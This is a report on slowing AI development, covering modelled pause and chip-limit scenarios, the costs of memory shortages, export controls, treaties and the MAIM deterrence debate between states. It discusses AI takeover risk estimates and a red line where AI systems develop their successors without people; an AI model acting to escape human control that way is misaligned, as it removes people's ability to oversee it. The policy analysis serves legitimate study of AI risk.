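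The 75% figure is much higher than many other estimates. One group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and AI researchers surveyed about extreme outcomes gave median answers of 5% to 10%. Even so, the best rules could pass the break-even test at a much lower starting risk. In one version, a company pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute into safety, and then follows its original development schedule a year late. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If all the dangers were scaled down so that the chance began at 1%, the pause would reduce it by about 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.75 needed to save lives among people now alive. The pause would not pass this test if the research were much less productive.

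Some combinations of safety and speed are impossible to guarantee. In Gan's scenario, safety research must halve the final model's danger almost six times to bring it below the fixed limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. If no milestone may slip by more than a year, development can take at most 30 months, so research must be at least 57% as productive as in the baseline to meet both limits.

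Gan finds a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as in the baseline. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI on its original schedule, a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. At the minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the company could be sure of the baseline productivity, 7.5 months of safety research alone would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1%.

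### Should the delay come early or late?

In Gan's basic scenario, the value of waiting another month is the danger that a month of safety research removes minus the danger of keeping the current model in use. At the start, waiting a month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By the sixteenth month, waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer.

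Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once a system capable of full-scale release exists. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it would be like, and use it to help with their work. He expects the biggest safety gains in the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts from a few months to a few years. He also models safety tests during the pause, with the developer launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails. In his model, this works better than choosing a launch date in advance.

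The disagreement is partly about how well early safety work carries over to later models. If safety research becomes three times as productive during Gan's 18-month period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the first day to the tenth month. But waiting until then improves the result by only about three percentage points. Gan's model begins when AI can already automate coding, so it doesn't cover whether to slow down years earlier.

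Chip limits are hard to time this precisely, because a cut in production takes months to reach data centres. If governments restrict chips now, most of the delay may come before researchers have the systems they most need to study. Bostrom lists chip export restrictions among the policies that probably slow AI even though governments adopt them mainly for other reasons. He also warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

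### Do chip limits make AI safer?

When a company chooses to slow its training, it keeps its chips and can use them for safety research or for customers. A limit on the chip supply leaves less compute for everything. If the stock of chips would have grown 2.5-fold in a year but doesn't grow, all uses of AI have to share 40% of the planned compute.

Gan measures the value of customer services by the square root of the compute behind them. On that measure, the chip limit would make services worth 37% less than planned by the end of the year, if customers kept the same share of compute. A pause that gave customers all of a company's compute, instead of 45%, would make services worth 49% more while it lasted, not counting the delay to better models. Hospitals and drug researchers who use AI would also lose compute under the chip limit, which would postpone some medical benefits that don't depend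 on superintelligence.

Safety researchers need many of the same chips. In a company filing, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it divides among research, customers and other uses. Scarcity makes each chip more valuable to customers. In the example above, by Gan's measure, customers would lose about 1.6 times as much from each unit of compute moved to safety as they would without the limit. A company might therefore cut safety research first unless a rule protected it.

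How much a chip limit slows safety research depends on whether the research needs a share of the available compute or a certain amount of it. Gan's models let compute grow under every rule, but their equations can also show what happens if the chip stock stops growing when the Automated Coder arrives. The development period then lasts almost 32 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe becomes:

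| Chips and safety research | If safety research depends on its share of compute | If it depends on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep growing, 5% for safety | 75% | 75% |
| Chip stock frozen, 5% for safety | 63% | 79% |
| Chips keep growing, 25% for safety | 46% | 31% |
| Chip stock frozen, 25% for safety | 26% | 34% |

A chip freeze alone lowers the danger by 12 points if safety research depends only on its share, and raises it by 4 points if the amount matters. The extra 14 months would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.9% of people now alive. The freeze easily passes the break-even test in the first case. It fails in the second, whether or not future people count, because it leads to deaths and also raises the danger.

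A chip limit would probably hinder some kinds of safety work more than others. Some need little compute. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, used only about $18,000 worth in their project on supervising stronger models. Testing the largest models takes far more, so the limit would make those tests harder to afford.

Raising the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 25% reduces the danger more than freezing chips does under either assumption. If the extra compute is taken from serving customers, their service gets worse but progress isn't delayed. Taking it from capability research slows progress, but research can be the cheaper source when a company spends most of its compute on it. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above the 64% at which research becomes the cheaper source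 in Gan's calculations.

Such a rule requires inspectors who can tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the same work can serve both. Governments can count chips more easily. A chip limit also leaves less hardware overhang than a pause in training. The table suggests that if governments limit chips, they should also require a minimum share for safety research. However, the limit itself may then add little if that research depends on the amount of compute.

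## Who bears the cost of chip restrictions, and who may impose them?

A chip shortage hurts some people much more than others, and many of those it hurts most live in countries that make no chips. Restrictions also give power to a government or to the companies that already own the hardware.

### What the memory shortage did to ordinary buyers

The best evidence on who loses from chip restrictions comes from a shortage that no government ordered. In late 2025, memory makers moved much of their supply to AI data centres, leaving phone and PC makers to compete for the rest. According to Digital Trends' *AI’s massive appetite could make cheap smartphones much harder to find*, prices of existing phone models rose by about 15% worldwide in 2026, but by 21% in India and only 5% in the United States. The mobile industry body GSMA estimates that an entry-level smartphone costs the poorest fifth of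 consumers about 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. A 15% price rise would increase those shares to 51% and 87%.

Higher memory costs affect cheap phones most. IT-Online's *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (2026) explains that an increase a $1,200 phone can absorb may wipe out the profit on a $200 phone. Manufacturers respond by dropping cheap models. The research firm IDC forecasts that sales of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. IDC also expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026. Part of that increase comes from the loss of cheap models, so the 15% figure is a better guide to what buyers pay for the same phone.

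Small firms do badly in a shortage because they buy at the current price. In Hong Kong, 16 gigabytes of computer memory went from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, and a seller of custom-built PCs quoted in *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) said his business had halved. Some big cloud companies, by contrast, have secured memory until 2030 or 2031. In the 1993 memory shortage, large computer makers with long contracts paid about $30 more per machine, while small ones paid $100 to $150 more.

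Universities and start-ups that rent AI chips get less computing for their money when rents rise. If the rent doubles, as it did for some users of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a fixed research grant buys half as much computing.

### Different restrictions have different losers

The shortage of 2026 came from high demand for AI chips, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if governments limited their production. Phone buyers would probably gain from such a limit:

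| Cause | Phone and PC buyers | Universities, small firms and poorer countries | Chip-making regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or blockade over Taiwan | Lose, as output of all electronics falls | Lose, as richer buyers outbid them | Lose most |
| Export ban | Little change | Lose if the ban covers their country | Lose some customers |
| Limit on making AI chips | Gain, as memory and wafers become available | Pay more for AI computing | Lose AI revenue |
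| Limit on large training runs | Little change if AI companies keep buying chips | Keep existing models but wait for better ones | Little change if AI companies keep buying chips |

According to IDC, AI orders and contracts take about half of the world's memory capacity. If a limit halved that share, other buyers would have 75% of capacity instead of 50%. Prices might fall by less than this suggests, because converting production lines takes time and memory makers could choose to produce less.

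Governments that want to limit AI chips would do much less harm to the poor if they left factories free to make chips for other products. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen warned that regulating all chip factories would probably keep processing power expensive, with fewer cheap devices and smaller supplies for developing countries. He added that delaying economic growth would also cause deaths, because poverty kills people.

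### What chipmaking costs the places that do it

For *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues asked 18 experts at a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 what was wrong with the chip industry and how to improve it. Nine of the experts came from industry, five from universities and four from policy. On the first day, small groups matched problems to stages of the supply chain, rated how likely and serious each was, and proposed remedies. On the second, they imagined the industry in 2030 and beyond, described an ideal future and listed what governments, companies and others would have to do to reach it.

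Four researchers sorted the participants' worksheets and the observers' notes into nine kinds of problem, including pollution, human rights and industrial espionage, and eleven kinds of recommendation. They then identified three conflicts that ran through the results:

- Countries that build their own fabs for security duplicate factories elsewhere, which multiplies the use of water and energy and the release of long-lasting chemicals.
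- Secrecy in the supply chain protects trade secrets but also hides pollution and risks to workers.
- High costs and export restrictions shut poorer and smaller countries out of chipmaking, and so out of decisions about AI.

The participants proposed a traffic-light label for the emissions from making a device, cooperation agreements between chip-making regions, and funding to spread expertise. The workshop helps show how these problems connect, but it doesn't measure how large any of them is. Most participants came from Germany or elsewhere in Europe, few were women, and Sony and the chipmaker Infineon helped organise the event. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues say future work should include workers and people living near production sites, and should weigh the proposals against their costs.

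They also cite surveys of semiconductor workplaces, which give firmer evidence of the risk to workers. The surveys found that a third of chemical products contained at least one trade-secret ingredient, and that only 29% of chemical constituents had official exposure limits. If export controls or fear of war lead countries to build more fabs, more communities will face these risks. A limit on chip production might reduce the risks, but it would also mean fewer jobs.

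A policy meant to slow Chinese AI could also leave people in Taiwan less safe, and they have no vote on American export rules. Taiwan's chip industry has long seemed to protect it, because an invasion would cut off supplies that China needs too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that export controls weaken this protection. The less China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if production stops, while American AI companies would still lose most of their supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress, however, that Taiwan's status remains mainly a political question for Beijing.

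### Does scarcity entrench the companies that already have chips?

A limit on production favours companies that already own chips, because newcomers can't easily catch up. Suppose a new company buys a tenth of all the AI chips made in a year. If the world's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, the company ends the year with 6% of the stock. If governments allow only enough production to replace old chips, and chips last five years, the company ends the year with 2%. The limit also makes existing chips more valuable, so their owners can charge higher, unearned rents.

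The rules for allocating new chips could reduce current owners' advantage. Under a cap-and-trade system like the one Kokotajlo describes for Plan A, a government that gave permits to current owners would increase that advantage. If it auctioned the permits, the public would receive some of the extra profit, but the richest companies could still outbid everyone else. Reserving some permits for universities and new companies would address that problem more directly.

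Governments also gain power from scarcity. Woodward and Rogoyski apply a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of an economic network can cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman's examples were bank messaging and the internet, but a country that controls one step in making chips has much the same power.

The concentration that gives governments this power also makes lawful oversight practical, because inspectors can monitor a few dozen plants but not thousands. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to monitor the chip supply chain much as inspectors monitor the material for nuclear weapons. Branwen also noted that fabs are so large and need so much power and water that a country would struggle to build a competitive one in secret.

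Some remedies for unequal access would therefore make oversight harder. The workshop's participants wanted open chip designs, second suppliers and transfers of expertise to new regions, which would all eventually give inspectors more to watch. One compromise would keep production concentrated but guarantee poorer countries computing time in monitored data centres. Those countries would then depend on whoever ran the data centres, so the guarantee would have to be hard to revoke.

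### Which restrictions are legitimate?

An American order in June 2026 showed how easily a government can withdraw access to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The government had published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. The order covered models rather than chips, but the government could restrict chips with as little warning.

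A restriction is easier to justify if the people it affects have some say in it, if its rules are public, and if somebody can challenge or end it. The main ways of restricting AI differ on all three counts:

| Means | Who agrees to it | Whom it binds without a say | What limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | Elected lawmakers, in a democracy | Foreign customers and suppliers | Courts and elections |
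| Export control by one state | That state's government | Foreign buyers, including allies | That state's courts; foreign buyers have little recourse |
| Treaty | The governments that sign | Countries that don't sign but feel its effects | Agreed inspections and a right to leave |
| Threats between states | Only the state making them | The threatened state, and anyone an attack would harm | Mainly fear of retaliation |

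A government has the strongest claim to restrict chips within its own country, but its laws can't stop foreign developers. Export controls affect people abroad without their consent, and they can lose support even among allies. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Some allies were among the countries facing limits, and they objected.

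One-sided controls also encourage other countries to build their own supply. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these controls to American control of GPS. Because the United States could deny the satellite signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If countries did the same with chips, the supply chain would become less concentrated, which would make a later treaty harder to enforce.

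A treaty is a more legitimate way to bind several countries, though how much more depends on who writes it. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI, but other countries might see it as two rivals dividing the market. MIRI's draft treaty gives each of those two countries a veto. Others would have more reason to accept such a treaty if it guaranteed them access to safe AI models and let them help decide when to lift the limits.

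The United States and China would first have to trust each other's motives. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that AI is unsuited to arms control based on counting weapons, and that slowing everyone else down would help China because China is behind. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese leaders see calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. A limit would seem unfair to one government or the other, depending on whether it preserved the American lead or let China catch up.

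### Should states threaten to disable one another's AI projects?

If no treaty is possible, governments might still restrain one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to dominate every other state, and its rivals could not rely on promises that it wouldn't. They would therefore threaten to disable its project before it succeeded. Because AI projects are vulnerable to such attacks, each state would expect an attempt at dominance to fail and would hold back.

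Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, respond in gradual steps rather than attack whenever they feel alarmed, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this line comes too late and is hard to see. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and a rival has to judge from outside. Inspections would help, but under the proposal a state gets inspections by threatening to attack, and it can't make a precise threat until it knows what the other side is doing. The problem has since become more pressing. By May 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's new code, but people still directed the research, so governments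 could easily disagree about how close the company was to the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold lies. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. Their reply shows that some vagueness is tolerable, but an advance inside an AI company may not be as obvious as a crippled power grid.

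Poor visibility makes false alarms likely. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of crossing the line in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real crossings but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without a crossing. About two in three alarms would then be false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that states can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win it. Automated intelligence systems could also introduce errors. The Standard's *Beyond the shadow war* mentions a military surveillance system that mistook a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear material.

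The threat may also be too weak or too dangerous. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, which might not deter a government that believed its survival was at stake. A stronger threat would have to extend beyond AI and could start a wider war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that deterrence could halt AI permanently, and they warn that open military attack would be the only option left if companies learned to resist sabotage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the unsettled question of whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

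Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object to the threat itself, which they call "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. They say the risk of escalation comes from the race and would exist without MAIM, so planned responses are better than improvised ones. This is a fair point against critics who would leave the race uncontrolled. However, any right to attack in self-defence would belong to China as much as to the United States, and each could sincerely believe the other was about to dominate it.

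MIRI would move the red line earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals can observe these activities more easily and would have longer to respond, though the benefits of AI would arrive later. Limits on chips would then become part of deterrence, and a treaty that both sides had accepted could too. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make the AI industry more resilient, which would reduce the temptation to attack without slowing American progress.

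### Why writers who favour delay reject private violence

Yudkowsky has said that governments acting under an international agreement should be prepared to enforce a ban on AI development by military force. Branwen also looked to governments and rejected violence by private groups.

One of his reasons is that people who turn to violence are usually those who see the danger as most urgent, and so are likely to have misjudged it most. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, the least cautious one decides for all. Suppose 50 groups consider an attack that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly believing the opposite. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 92%.

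Branwen also expected violence to fail. Terrorist groups achieve their aims only a few per cent of the time and often turn the public against their cause. Governments suppress them, and the chip industry would protect its plants and rebuild elsewhere. A group attacking the plants would also struggle to keep its members, since success would mean only that chips stopped improving. Environmental extremists achieved little more than petty arson and vandalism, even though far more people shared their concerns.

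The moral case against an attack doesn't depend on these mostly practical reasons. An attack could injure or kill people who never agreed to bear that risk, and nobody could vote on it, appeal against it or repeal it. It would probably also damage lawful efforts, because companies would become more secretive and governments might treat everyone who favours delay as a threat.

The unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. If several states each reserve the right to disable a rival's AI project, the most alarmed one can decide for all of them by acting alone. Requiring them to agree first would prevent rash attacks, but it would also let one member protect a state that is cheating. The veto over inspections in MIRI's draft treaty has the same problem.

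### Should researchers publish weak points in the supply chain?

Anyone who studies how a chip shortage would affect AI has to describe what the industry depends on, and that information could help someone who wants to cause a shortage. Branwen defended studying the subject in public because few people realised how fragile chip production was, and because countries might not be ready for a war over Taiwan. Forecasters also need this information, as do voters who have to judge export controls or a treaty.

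Publishing weaknesses in the chip supply can also lead to repairs. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, the United States pressed TSMC to build in Arizona because it recognised how much it relied on Taiwan. Secrecy also does harm. For example, undisclosed chemicals make it harder to protect workers in chip plants.

The risk of publishing depends largely on how specific the information is. Governments already know which countries and companies dominate each step of chip production, so a hostile state would learn little from published market shares or recovery times. An account of how to disrupt a particular plant would help an attacker far more and add almost nothing to a forecast or public debate. Researchers can share such findings privately with companies and governments, giving them time to act. Here too, one incautious author can publish what everyone else has chosen to withhold. Researchers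 who find something sensitive should therefore consult others before publishing it, and should be more cautious if several colleagues have already withheld it.

Even an analysis with no sensitive detail can do harm by making leaders more afraid. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that perceptions in Washington and Beijing matter most. They suggest that China's leaders may think time is running out in which losing Taiwan's chips would seriously slow American AI, and that fear of a permanent American advantage could tempt them to act before then. Analysts can reduce this danger by stating how uncertain such an advantage is and estimating how soon other factories could replace the lost supply.
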